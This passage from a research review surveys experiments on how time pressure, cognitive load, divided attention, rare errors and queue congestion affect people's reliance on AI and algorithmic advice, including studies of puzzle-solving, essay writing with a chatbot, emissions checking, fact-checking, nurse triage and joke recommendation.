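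The effect of cutting the observation time depended on the task. The time to reconsider had a clearer effect. Participants usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to think about its suggestion. They also tended to stick to their first answers in general. This looks like neglect of the advice, since someone who already has an answer and only a moment to evaluate a different one can easily keep the first.

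The emergency medicine paper discussed earlier concluded from previous studies that having less time before the advice makes people rely on it more, and having more time after it makes them less likely to follow it blindly. The results of Cao and colleagues only partly fit this conclusion. People with more time to reconsider may well reject more bad advice, but in these tasks they followed more advice overall. Whether that helped them depends on how often the AI was right when it disagreed with them.

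Swaroop and colleagues did not limit the two periods independently. Their participants who saw advice after a first answer had a recommended 60 seconds to answer and then 20 to reconsider. Under time pressure, over-reliance in this group rose only from 36% to 44%, a change they call marginal. These participants were also slower under time pressure than those who saw the advice with the puzzle (55 seconds against 41) and over-relied less, with similar accuracy. Without time pressure, the two groups did not differ reliably in speed, over-reliance or accuracy, so someone who ran the experiment with no time limit would have concluded that the order of answer and advice hardly matters.

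Without time pressure, the group that received a mixture over-relied more on advice shown with the puzzle than did people who always received it that way, possibly because they valued help more when it was scarce. This difference disappeared under time pressure. The mixture group's overall over-reliance was lower with time pressure than without it, so even within one experiment, time pressure did not change over-reliance in the same direction for every group.

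Participants also differed considerably from one another. Swaroop and colleagues divided them into a half that over-relied on the AI more and a half that over-relied less. Under time pressure, both halves scored higher than people without an AI, but only the half that over-relied less achieved synergy by also outscoring the AI itself. This difference is partly a result of how the groups were defined, because people who copy the AI's errors are unlikely to outscore it. In a more informative check, the researchers classified people by their first ten minutes, measured their accuracy in the last ten, and found the same pattern. People's tendency to over-rely was therefore stable for at least 20 minutes, though short personality questionnaires did not reliably predict it.

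The order of answer and advice mattered most for the people who over-relied more. When these people received the mixture under time pressure, their accuracy on hard puzzles was 55% if the advice came with the puzzle and 70% if it came after they had given a first answer. For the others, answering first took longer and gave similar accuracy on hard puzzles. This was an exploratory comparison within a small subgroup, so the result needs testing in a new experiment before it is used to guide design.

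Answering first may also lead people to ignore good advice. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared showing participants the AI's findings alongside an X-ray with having them give a diagnosis first. Swaroop and colleagues report that time spent on the task did not differ between the two orders in that study. They also point out that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after putting effort into their own diagnosis.

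Haduong and Smith also asked for a first answer in their hotel-review experiment, but set a single 30-second limit for the decision. They split 302 participants into three groups of about 100. The first group saw only the AI's prediction, the second also saw highlighting on the words behind it, and the third also read a short justification written by ChatGPT. They had given ChatGPT the predicted label and asked it to explain it, so it justified wrong predictions as well as right ones.

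Time pressure lowered scores most in the group that read ChatGPT's justifications, where both the RAIR and the RSR fell (p < 0.01 for each, uncorrected for multiple tests). Both also fell in the group that saw highlighted words. In the group with no explanation, the RSR fell but the RAIR hardly changed. ChatGPT's justifications had improved both scores when participants were not under time pressure. Time pressure eliminated this benefit, perhaps because participants had less time to judge whether a paragraph made sense.

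Haduong and Smith interpret these results as heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant wrote that in the timed cases "I ended up relying on the AI's decision". But if people had only relied on the AI more, they would also have switched to right advice more often, which would have raised their RAIR. In the two groups with explanations, people accepted more of the wrong advice and less of the right advice, so time pressure seems mainly to have made them worse at telling right advice from wrong. A statistical model of all the conditions gives stronger evidence that over-reliance increased than that under-reliance did. It links time pressure to a lower RSR and slightly lower accuracy, but shows no clear direction for the RAIR. The individual scores are also noisy, since each person saw only eight reviews under time pressure, four of them with wrong advice.

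When Haduong and Smith first posted the paper in 2024, they claimed in the title that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decisions. They later changed the title to say only that pressure influences these decisions. In the revised results, the threat of losing money made people take longer without making them reliably more accurate, and the time limit made their decisions worse. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that pressure helps is relying on the older version.

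### Longer tasks with a language model

Accepting or rejecting a recommendation about one puzzle can take seconds, but people using a language model can also decide when to consult it and how much of the work to hand over. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people the role of a city councillor. A company that had contaminated the local water was offering to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, and wrote an essay defending their decision on the offer.

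Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In a pilot without a limit, people took about 20 minutes. A chatbot based on GPT-4o, with all the documents loaded, was available for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. The essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

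| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays when given 10 minutes, but those who began without it did best when given 30. This dependence on time is statistically reliable overall (p < 0.001), but several of the differences between individual groups are not. With 10 minutes, the two groups that had the chatbot from the start scored reliably higher than the late-access group, but neither scored reliably higher than the group with no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed reliably. The best-supported result is that the extra 20 minutes helped people who had the chatbot from the start very little.

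The reason may be that people who started with the chatbot neglected the case even when they had time to study it. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that did not also appear in the chatbot's replies. With the longer limit, this number rose by about two among people who started alone, but by less than 0.3 among those who started with the chatbot. The second group also consulted hardly any more documents while writing. Given 30 minutes, people with constant access to the chatbot later recalled the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people who never had it.

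Participants also left much of the advice unused. When they had 30 minutes and constant access to the chatbot, its replies contained an average of 6.7 valid arguments, while their essays contained 4.4. Some people may have left arguments out on purpose, and the scoring rewards quantity. Still, a participant who carefully worked through the chatbot's replies could have scored higher than the average person in any group.

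Late access to the chatbot worked well only when people had time to use it. In the 10-minute condition, people with late access had the chatbot for just over three minutes and added 0.7 arguments on average in that time. Of these people, 38% reported that they could not use it effectively. In the 30-minute condition, people with late access wrote less one-sided essays than people without a chatbot, with about the same number of arguments. Some who had argued only against the company's offer asked the chatbot for pros and cons and then added points in favour of the offer.

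Zhi and colleagues found no instance in their own tests and pilots of the chatbot misrepresenting a document. The experiment therefore contained little or no wrong advice, and its results concern the harm from neglecting the case when the advice is sound. GPT-4o is also well behind the models of late 2026. A current model would probably help people more in 10 minutes, and might let them skip the documents altogether.

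The validation study of *Offloading Score* used a longer and more realistic task, building a web application. The score estimates the share of steps that developers saved by using AI. It averaged 0.45 for developers with one hour and 0.31 for those with four (p = 0.018). Those with one hour also reused the AI's output more directly and went back and forth with it less. The study's design assumed such a difference, but the result could have gone the other way, so it is still some evidence that a tight deadline leads to more delegation. Both groups reported almost the same mental load (3.63 and 3.56), which suggests that they delegated enough to keep the work manageable, or that the questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect the strain.

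Developers who delegated more also tended to understand the finished code less well. The few who had fairly high scores and understood the code well had used the AI to learn about parts of the task that were new to them.

### Why a deadline can raise or lower reliance

Earlier studies of automated aids had already produced conflicting results. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites work by Rice and colleagues in 2008 that found people depended more on automation under time pressure, and work by Rieger and Manzey in 2022 that found they depended less. Much of the disagreement among the newer experiments makes sense given what a hurried participant could do fastest in each.

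| Experiment | When the advice appears | Fastest response | Effect of less time on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice with the puzzle | At the start | Copy the recommendation | Up |
| Rosbach and colleagues | At the start of the assisted round | Enter a figure near the AI's | Up, modestly |
| *Offloading Score* | Whenever the developer asks | Hand over a subtask | Up |
| Cao and colleagues, less time to reconsider | After a first answer | Keep the first answer | Usually down |
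| Zhi and colleagues, late access | In the last third | Carry on writing | Little use of the chatbot |
| Haduong and Smith | After a first answer | Keep the first answer | More wrong advice accepted, and in some groups less right advice |

Swaroop and colleagues attribute the influence of early advice to anchoring, the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it with effort. People in a hurry stop adjusting sooner, so if the AI's recommendation comes first, they end up close to it. By the same reasoning, people who have already committed to an answer should end up close to that answer, which is what Cao and colleagues observed when they gave people less time to reconsider.

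The pathology experiment fits this pattern because, in practice, it worked like an experiment that shows the advice from the start. The participants had made their own estimates before they saw any advice, but they had done so two weeks earlier. When the assisted round began, nobody had a fresh answer to defend, and the AI's figure was on the screen beside the image.

Limiting time only before the advice appears has a less predictable effect. People can give a weak first answer that they readily abandon, or a quick one that they keep because they have no reason to doubt it. The outcome may depend on whether they can tell that they did badly. Someone who had too little time to count a crowd of objects probably knows that the estimate is rough, but someone who made a quick mistake in a reasoning problem may not notice. This explanation would fit the finding that the effect of observation time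 depended on the task, though Cao and colleagues did not set out to test it.

The effort of using advice, and not only the order in which it arrives, could also explain whether people use it under time pressure. Copying a recommended medicine takes a click, while ignoring it means working through a list of rules. For a councillor with three minutes left and a half-written essay, consulting a chatbot means composing a question, reading the reply and revising the text. This matches the prediction of rational inattention that people under pressure drop whichever source takes more effort to use. The experiments cannot separate this explanation from anchoring, because the early advice was nearly always the easiest to follow. Separating them would require an experiment that keeps the order and the deadline fixed but makes following the advice slower, for instance by asking people to enter a reason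 for following it.

The results of Haduong and Smith are the hardest to fit into either account. Their participants accepted more wrong advice under the time limit, whereas both accounts predict that people with a first answer to fall back on will refuse more advice, right or wrong. Unaided accuracy on these reviews is close to chance, so participants may not have been very attached to their first answers. They also used only about 20 of the 30 seconds available, so the limit seems to have affected them more by making them feel rushed than by denying them time.

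Time pressure may also increase reliance by lowering people's confidence, but there is little evidence for this. In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 30 computing students advise an AI that was playing Pac-Man, with either unlimited time or five seconds to reply. Time pressure lowered the students' confidence in themselves but did not change their trust in the AI. However, the students were giving the AI advice rather than taking advice from it. In the pathology study, participants relied more on the AI under time pressure, but their average confidence fell only from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

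### What short online tasks cannot show

Most of these deadlines were weakly enforced. In the experiments of Swaroop and colleagues, Haduong and Smith, and Rosbach and colleagues, people could still answer after time ran out, and the largest penalty was the loss of a 50-cent bonus. But Zhi and colleagues ended the task at the deadline. At work, lateness usually affects someone else, such as the next patient in a queue. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one.

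The AI in the alien puzzles, like the one in the hotel-review experiments, gave flawed advice far more often than a useful system would, so participants had a reason to keep checking it. Someone whose AI is wrong once in several hundred cases has much less reason to check, and may stop even without a deadline. A session of 20 or 30 decisions is too short to measure this, because such an AI would probably make no mistakes in it.

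Short tasks also remove most of the choices that a professional under pressure has. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, a 2025 study, gave people as little as 4 seconds per scenario. In that time nobody can order a test, ask a colleague or put the case aside until later. When professionals catch an AI's mistake, it is also often because they know something that isn't on the screen. Everything needed to solve the alien puzzles was visible, which made the AI's reasoning unusually easy to check.

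The largest gap concerns habit. In the first alien experiment, a single five-minute block with a time limit changed how people worked after the limit was removed. If that carries over to real jobs, a worker who learns to use an AI during a busy period may keep checking it only briefly when things are quiet. Comparing the worker's busy and quiet days would then show little effect of time pressure, even if time pressure had created the habit.

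## Experiments that make the task harder or divide attention

People miss an AI's mistakes even without a deadline. The case may be too hard for them to judge, their attention may be on another task, or they may have decided that checking isn't worth the effort. The remedy depends on the reason. More time won't help people who don't know enough to judge the case, and a nurse who is busy on the phone won't catch more mistakes by knowing more. But most experiments record only whether people missed the mistake, so their results don't show why.

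### Monitoring a machine while doing something else

Psychologists studied divided attention in aircraft cockpits decades before modern AI. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers use a simplified flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They kept a cursor on a target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers were supposed to catch.

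When the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, volunteers detected only 33% of the ones it missed. When its performance alternated between good and poor, they detected 82%. The two versions missed about the same number overall, so the difference came from how steady the system was. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they did well with either version.

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on it in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and attributed it to a shift of attention. People with several things to do look less at the machine and more at their manual tasks. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not remove it.

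These results are old, and the numbers don't carry over to current AI. The volunteers were watching gauges for a machine's failures, while someone using AI advice has a recommendation to weigh on every case. But the experiments do resemble one common use of AI, in which a system flags the cases that need attention and shows nothing for the rest. A nurse whose dashboard shows no warning has in effect been advised that the patient is fine, and can follow that advice without noticing that there was a decision to make.

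### Learning to trust an AI while busy

People need attention to learn how good an AI is, as well as to check its advice on a particular case. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (*Human Factors*, 2026) presents its results as evidence that cognitive load disturbs only some of the ways people revise their trust from one trial to the next.

Load could raise or lower reliance, depending on what people stop noticing. If a busy person notices the AI's glaring mistakes but not the many times it is right, trust would fall after each mistake and recover slowly, leading to under-reliance. If load instead makes people miss the mistakes, trust would keep rising, leading to over-reliance. A single trust questionnaire at the end of a session would be a poor way to tell which process was at work.

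### When correcting the AI takes extra work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied the effort of disagreeing with the AI to measure its effect, which the deadline experiments could not show. They showed 2,784 online participants ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it that an AI had supposedly extracted, and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes language models make on this task.

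Half of the participants only had to click "incorrect" to flag an error, while the other half also had to type in the right value. The second group flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones, as one would expect if some people agree with the AI to avoid work.

Accuracy, however, was 68% in the group that had to type a correction and 66% in the other, and the difference disappeared in a regression that accounted for participants' characteristics and time on the task. People who had to supply a value also rejected fewer correct figures, which offset the extra errors they accepted. Looking for the right number may have shown some of them that the AI's figure was correct.

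The balance between these effects depends on how often the AI is wrong. Beck and colleagues scored seven of the ten tables, and four of those seven contained an error. As an invented example, suppose that having to type a correction makes people accept five more of every 100 wrong figures and five more of every 100 right ones. With four errors in seven, accuracy falls by less than a percentage point. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, accuracy rises by 4.5 points, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude that making corrections harder had improved the checking, even though people accepted a larger share of the errors.

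Participants caught far fewer errors when they had to understand the reporting rules to spot them. They caught 31% of these, compared with 82% of misspelled or invented values, such as a figure with two digits confused, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. In one table the AI's figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

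Flagging took the same effort for every kind of error, so the low rates on these tables are probably due to difficulty. Participants also spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, and Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already doing their best. But the bonus was £0.75 and went only to the top tenth of participants, so it was a weak test of whether people would try harder for a larger reward.

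Attitudes toward AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half accepted fewer wrong figures and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes a similar result with a chatbot that sometimes gave faulty advice. People who generally trusted technology more followed the faulty advice more often, while those who enjoyed thinking hard, or were good at solving unfamiliar problems, rejected it more often.

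The attitude result, which Beck and colleagues treat as their most important, is not a case for hiring sceptics. Suspicion helps when more than half of the figures are wrong, but if one in 20 were wrong, the sceptics' false alarms could easily outweigh the extra errors they caught. The attitudes were also not randomly assigned, so other differences between the sceptics and the other participants could explain part of the result.

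The AI was right on the first three tables for half of the participants and wrong on all three for the other half, but the two groups performed about equally on the remaining seven. This may be partly because people can only learn from mistakes they notice.

### Confident and uncertain predictions

People also use the advice itself to decide how much effort a case deserves. In the first stage of the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

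That comparison alone doesn't show that the advice reduced their effort, because the statements that are easy for an AI may be easy for people too. A second stage dealt with this by having people judge some statements without seeing the AI's estimate. The saving in time due to the advice could then be measured separately for each range of estimates:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Change in time when people see it |
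|---|---|
| Below 25% | 4.4 seconds less |
| 25% to 75% | 1.0 second less |
| Above 75% | 7.0 seconds less |

People spent an average of about 48 seconds without the AI's estimate, so they weren't abandoning the task. They saved effort mainly where the AI offered an answer.

This loss of effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right from their own information alone. Seeing the AI's estimate lowered this rate by 2.7 percentage points for statements the AI rated as probably false, and hardly changed it for the others.

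Overconfidence reduced accuracy more. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment added useful information. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate had they followed it. Of the statements people rated definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that removing overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's tendency to undervalue the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Many participants checked less and still overruled the AI, so the experiment gives little support to the common assumption that less effort means more over-reliance.

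Overruling the AI reduces accuracy more as the AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o without internet access, which was right on 73% of the statements. Agarwal and colleagues later ran GPT-5.6 Sol with web search on a sample of the statements, and it was right on 86.4%. If people responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right 83.0% of the time, less often than the newer model alone.

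Professionals may respond differently. In an interview reported in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring explains that the radiologists discussed earlier judged their own ability fairly well, unlike the fact-checkers. They became more accurate when the AI's prediction was confident, but they did worse with an uncertain prediction than with no AI, apparently because they counted the same evidence twice.

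### Nurses and misleading predictions

Nurses assessing patients are in a better position to catch an AI's mistakes than the fact-checkers, who had a hard task and little expertise in it. Morey, Rayo and Woods tested tools that help nurses recognise patients who are about to have an emergency. They report the study in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025) and give more detail in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the simulation, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a percentage giving the patient's risk of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant vital signs, or with both.

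The researchers scored how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants scored 53% to 67% higher with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% lower with the most misleading ones. A 100% drop would mean that the ratings no longer separated the two groups, so at worst participants seem to have been slightly more worried about the stable patients than about those in danger. Adding the notes to the percentage made no significant difference.

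Difficulty can't explain why the AI's wrong predictions misled participants, because this happened in cases that participants handled easily on their own but on which the AI performed poorly. The researchers also reject lack of effort as an explanation, because participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They conclude that the AI changed how participants thought about the patient.

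That may be right, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Someone who looks at a chart less carefully after seeing "low risk" will also fail to recognise that the prediction is wrong. To rule out reduced effort, one would want to know how long participants spent on each chart and which readings they looked at. Alternatively, people may look at the same readings but interpret them differently. A rising heart rate might seem alarming on its own but unimportant next to a low risk score. In that case, telling nurses to look more carefully would do little good.

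The figures for the best and worst predictions also can't be averaged to judge the tool as a whole. If every prediction were either the best or the worst kind, the gains and losses would cancel out only when the AI misled nurses in roughly 36% of cases. No hospital would knowingly keep a tool that bad, so average performance would look good for almost any tool a hospital would consider, however badly nurses did on the few cases where it failed.

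### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that something different would help people catch more mistakes:

| Why the mistake got through | What should help | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The case is too hard | More knowledge, or an easier case | Beck and colleagues: participants caught 31% of errors that required the reporting rules and 82% of misspelled or invented values |
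| Attention is elsewhere | Removing the other task | The 1993 flight simulation: people monitored well when they had nothing else to do |
| Checking isn't worth the effort | A larger reward, or less work to correct the AI | Beck and colleagues: people accepted more wrong figures when they had to type a correction |

None of these experiments separates effort, difficulty and divided attention. *Bias in the Loop* comes closest, because it randomly varied the effort of correcting the AI and also included errors of different difficulty. But it had no second task, and its hard and easy errors appeared in different tables. The flight simulation isolates divided attention fairly well, although the volunteers with one task and those with three took part in separate experiments.

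The evidence is weakest for the effect of difficulty. Beck and colleagues cite work by Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju in 2023 in which people disagreed with the AI more often on complex or uncertain tasks, and were less accurate. Cao (2026) registered a trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, that should provide clearer evidence. About 600 people in China and the United States will each do eight reasoning tasks, and the trial will vary both the difficulty of the task and whether the AI's recommendation is right. Accuracy on hard tasks should fall only when the advice is wrong if difficulty simply makes people follow the AI more, but it should fall whether the advice is right or wrong if difficulty makes people worse at using advice.

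Even that trial won't show whether people follow wrong advice on a hard task because they can't judge it or because they are unwilling to spend the effort. Offering some participants a large reward for catching a mistake would distinguish the two. If the reward helps, they were able to judge the advice. Giving half of the participants a second task would let the same experiment test a third explanation, divided attention.

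### Whether people miss rare errors more often

People probably miss more of an AI's mistakes when mistakes are rare, although the evidence is mostly indirect. The best-known result comes from a 2005 visual search study without AI, in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images that resembled luggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Looking for a mistake in an AI's output is similar because the searcher nearly always finds nothing.

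*AI‑augmented decision‑making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on matching faces to photographs, describes experiments in which people followed a more accurate AI more often, even when nobody had told them how accurate it was. In another experiment, people followed the AI more when the researchers merely described it as more accurate. Someone who follows an AI more readily will usually follow more of its mistakes too, so each mistake by a highly accurate AI is more likely to be accepted.

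In Kokje and colleagues' experiments, the AI was right 92.5% of the time, which made it closer to a useful system than the advisers in most laboratory studies. They did not vary its error rate. People who saw the advice only when it contradicted their first answer were less likely to follow it. This can reduce over-reliance, but when an AI is that accurate, most disagreements are probably the person's mistake, so people missed good advice.

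In the first of these face-matching experiments, each person judged 160 pairs of faces, and 12 of the pairs came with a wrong prediction. If the AI were wrong once in 100 cases, a person would have to judge 1,200 pairs to see 12 errors.

The model of rational inattention described earlier gives a sharp prediction. Take a person who examines a case until they are 90% sure of the answer, and a pool of cases split evenly between good and bad. The AI is equally accurate on both kinds, and the person knows how accurate it is. The model then implies the following:

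| AI accuracy | Share of the AI's errors that the person catches | AI errors accepted per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 56% | 8.8 |
| 85% | 38% | 9.4 |
| 90% | 0% | 10 |
| 95% | 0% | 5 |
| 99% | 0% | 1 |

As the AI improves from 70% to 90%, the person checks less and accepts slightly more of its errors. Final accuracy stays at 90% because the person also wrongly overrules the AI less often. Above 90%, the person is satisfied with the AI's answer alone and stops checking. Every error then gets through, but there are fewer of them. So people can miss a larger share of an AI's errors while the total number of errors that get through falls.

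Real people are unlikely to stop checking so abruptly. The fact-checkers kept overruling the AI even when it was very confident. Occasional overrides like these will catch some rare errors, but they will also reject a lot of good advice. If an AI is right 99% of the time and a person overrules it at random in one case out of ten, then in 1,000 cases they will reject, on average, one wrong answer and 99 right ones.

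## Laboratory studies of queues and forecasting

In the experiments described so far, participants who decided slowly lost time or money but kept nobody else waiting. In many jobs, a slow decision also delays other people. In an example from *Diagnostic Accuracy in Congested Environments*, a triage nurse who orders another test will probably make a better diagnosis, but the other patients wait longer. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, analysed this tradeoff with a mathematical model of a queue, and other operations researchers have since studied queues in laboratory experiments.

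A queue has an advantage over a countdown as a source of time pressure because the pressure comes from the work itself. The researcher sets only how often customers arrive, and the pressure grows when the person is slow and eases when they catch up.

### How a delay spreads along a queue

Suppose that customers arrive at random, with an average gap of *a* seconds between them, and that one worker takes *s* seconds on average to serve each. The system load is then *s*/*a*. In the standard model of such a queue, where service times also vary at random, the average time from a customer's arrival to the end of their service is

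$$T=\frac{s}{1-s/a}$$

| Average service time | Customer's total time, arrivals every 16 seconds | Customer's total time, arrivals every 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 9.6 seconds | 24 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 12.4 seconds | 56 seconds |

If the worker slows down from 6 seconds to 7, each customer spends about 3 seconds longer at the quiet desk and 32 seconds longer at the busy one. At 8 seconds, the busy queue keeps growing. Whether consulting an AI saves the worker a second per case or adds one therefore matters far more at a busy desk.

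### Recommending jokes to a line of customers

In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) had participants recommend jokes to customers at a simulated service desk. About 400 people took part, according to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* For each customer, the participant saw the customer's ratings of four jokes, on a scale from −10 to 10, and then recommended one of eight others. The same 12 jokes were used throughout, so participants could get to know them.

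The experiment had five rounds of five minutes each. In the high-load condition, a customer arrived every 8 seconds on average, or about 37 per round, and waiting customers appeared as a line of yellow circles at the side of the screen. Some participants received advice from a good algorithm, some from a worse one, and some received none.

Participants earned money for each customer they served. Part of the payment depended on the customer's rating of the joke and part on the time since the customer had arrived, including time in line. For example, participants earned 16 cents for a customer who received a recommendation after 23.5 seconds and rated the joke 6.5. They earned nothing for customers still in line at the end of a round.

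Eight seconds is a short time to compare four ratings with eight jokes. Someone who took 12 seconds per customer would serve about 25 of the 37 in a round, and the last customer served would have waited about 100 seconds.

According to the instructions from Snyder and colleagues, participants got advice by pressing a button that both displayed the algorithm's choice and selected it, so that one more click sent it to the customer. Participants could therefore neglect the advice by serving every customer without pressing the button, or neglect the ratings by pressing it every time without reading them.

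Participants used the advice more when the algorithm was better and when the load was high. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better algorithm recommended better jokes, and those with the worse one recommended slightly worse jokes.

The effect on speed was more limited. Throughput time, the time from a customer's arrival to the recommendation, fell below the no-algorithm level only when participants had both a high load and the better algorithm. Under the experiment's payoffs, participants in every condition would have benefited from working faster, so their slowness was a mistake.

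The main reason is that people can spend time weighing advice. A participant who studies the ratings, picks a joke, asks the algorithm and then compares the two choices has done more work than someone with no algorithm. Suppose, hypothetically, that choosing alone takes 10 seconds, choosing and then weighing the advice takes 12 in total, and sending the algorithm's choice unexamined takes 3. The algorithm then saves time overall only if the participant sends its choice unexamined for more than two customers in nine. In the models of limited attention described earlier, AI input can also raise effort, but the extra effort is worthwhile.

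Participants with a high load and the better algorithm were faster than the other groups, even among the customers for whom they used the advice. They were especially quick in the later rounds, when they increasingly sent the algorithm's choice by default. They were neglecting the individual case, but this worked out well here because the algorithm was good, it used the same four ratings that the participant could see, and a bad joke cost a few cents.

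Keppler concludes that managers should decide whether they want an algorithm mainly for speed or mainly for accuracy. An organisation that wants speed needs staff to accept most advice without much thought. If it wants staff to catch mistakes, it has to give them time and shouldn't count on shorter queues as well.

### Pressure or practice

A high load makes each second more valuable, but it also gives people more experience of the algorithm. At one arrival every 8 seconds, participants saw nearly 190 customers over the five rounds, more than those with a lower load. In *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, an earlier version of the study that also tested ways of teaching people about the algorithm, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2022) reported that the effect of load on reliance grew over time. They attributed the growth to the extra experience and feedback that busy participants got.

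So some of the apparent effect of time pressure may come from practice. Comparing participants after the same number of customers, instead of the same number of minutes, would help to separate the two. If practice accounts for most of the effect, an employer's staff could quickly learn to use a good algorithm during quiet periods, without waiting for a rush.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the editorial for the journal issue that carried the article, calls this process "learning by using" and describes it as learning without explicit feedback on performance. That seems a little too strong, because the screen displayed the payoff from the last customer served, so participants could see how well the jokes they sent had been received. They couldn't see how the customer would have rated a suggestion they had turned down, much as the doctor in the earlier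 model never finds out about patients who don't have a biopsy. A participant who started out suspicious of the algorithm and rarely used it would have had little chance to discover that it was good.

Snyder's summary is that "workers have to trust an algorithm to take its advice quickly". The results fit that, but they also fit a simpler account, in which people speed up because they get bored after checking the advice many times. The two accounts differ in what happens if the algorithm gets worse. People who trusted it for its good results should notice the bad ones and slow down again, while people who had merely stopped checking might keep taking its advice quickly.

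### Trading accuracy for speed without an AI

The joke recommenders may have been slow because of the algorithm, or people may manage queues badly with or without one. Kremer and de Véricourt (2023), in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, tested how people balance accuracy against delay without AI. Participants could gather more information before each diagnosis, but this took time and let the queue grow.

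A formal model supplied the best policy for comparison. When the queue is short, gathering information delays few cases, so the person should gather plenty. As the queue grows, the person should settle for less, and at some point should diagnose without any test or before a pending result arrives.

Participants reacted too weakly to the queue. They stopped testing too early when it was short and too late when it was long, either ordering tests they should have skipped or waiting for results they should have done without. Their diagnoses were less accurate and their congestion costs higher than under the best policy.

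People can end up both slower and less accurate, even though more testing normally improves accuracy while taking more time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a diagnosis is right 70% of the time after one test, 80% after two and 86% after three, and that each test takes a minute. Five people are waiting behind one patient in four, and nobody is waiting behind the others.

| Policy | Accuracy | Waiting imposed on others, per busy-period patient |
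|---|---|---|
| Always two tests | 80% | 10 minutes |
| Three tests when quiet, one when busy | 82% | 5 minutes |

A person who always runs two tests misses the chance to run a third in quiet periods, when it would delay nobody, and holds up five people at busy times for a second test that adds relatively little.

These results suggest a correction to models of limited attention. In *Queue & AI*, for example, the reviewer should approve a draft unread if its risk is below a threshold, and congestion raises that threshold. Real reviewers probably adjust in the same direction but not far enough, so they would spend too long on safe drafts when rushed and check too little when things are quiet. Managers who worry about hurried staff can easily overlook the second error, because they tend to assume that a lighter load will lead to careful checking.

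Participants in the joke experiment were too slow at every load, whereas those in Kremer and de Véricourt's study were too quick at low loads. These findings need not conflict, because stopping early in a diagnostic task forgoes the new information another test would provide, while spending another ten seconds guessing which of two jokes a customer would prefer probably adds very little.

### Mixing two forecasts at a fixed weight

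The joke algorithm used the same ratings as the person it advised. At work, people often have private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm has no data on. For instance, a fashion retailer's manager may notice on social media that a style is catching on, while the company's forecasting algorithm has only past sales. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied what people do with such knowledge when they can also see an algorithm's forecast.

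Balakrishnan and colleagues expected people to average the algorithm's forecast with their own, giving it the same weight for every product, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. The researchers call this naïve advice-weighting.

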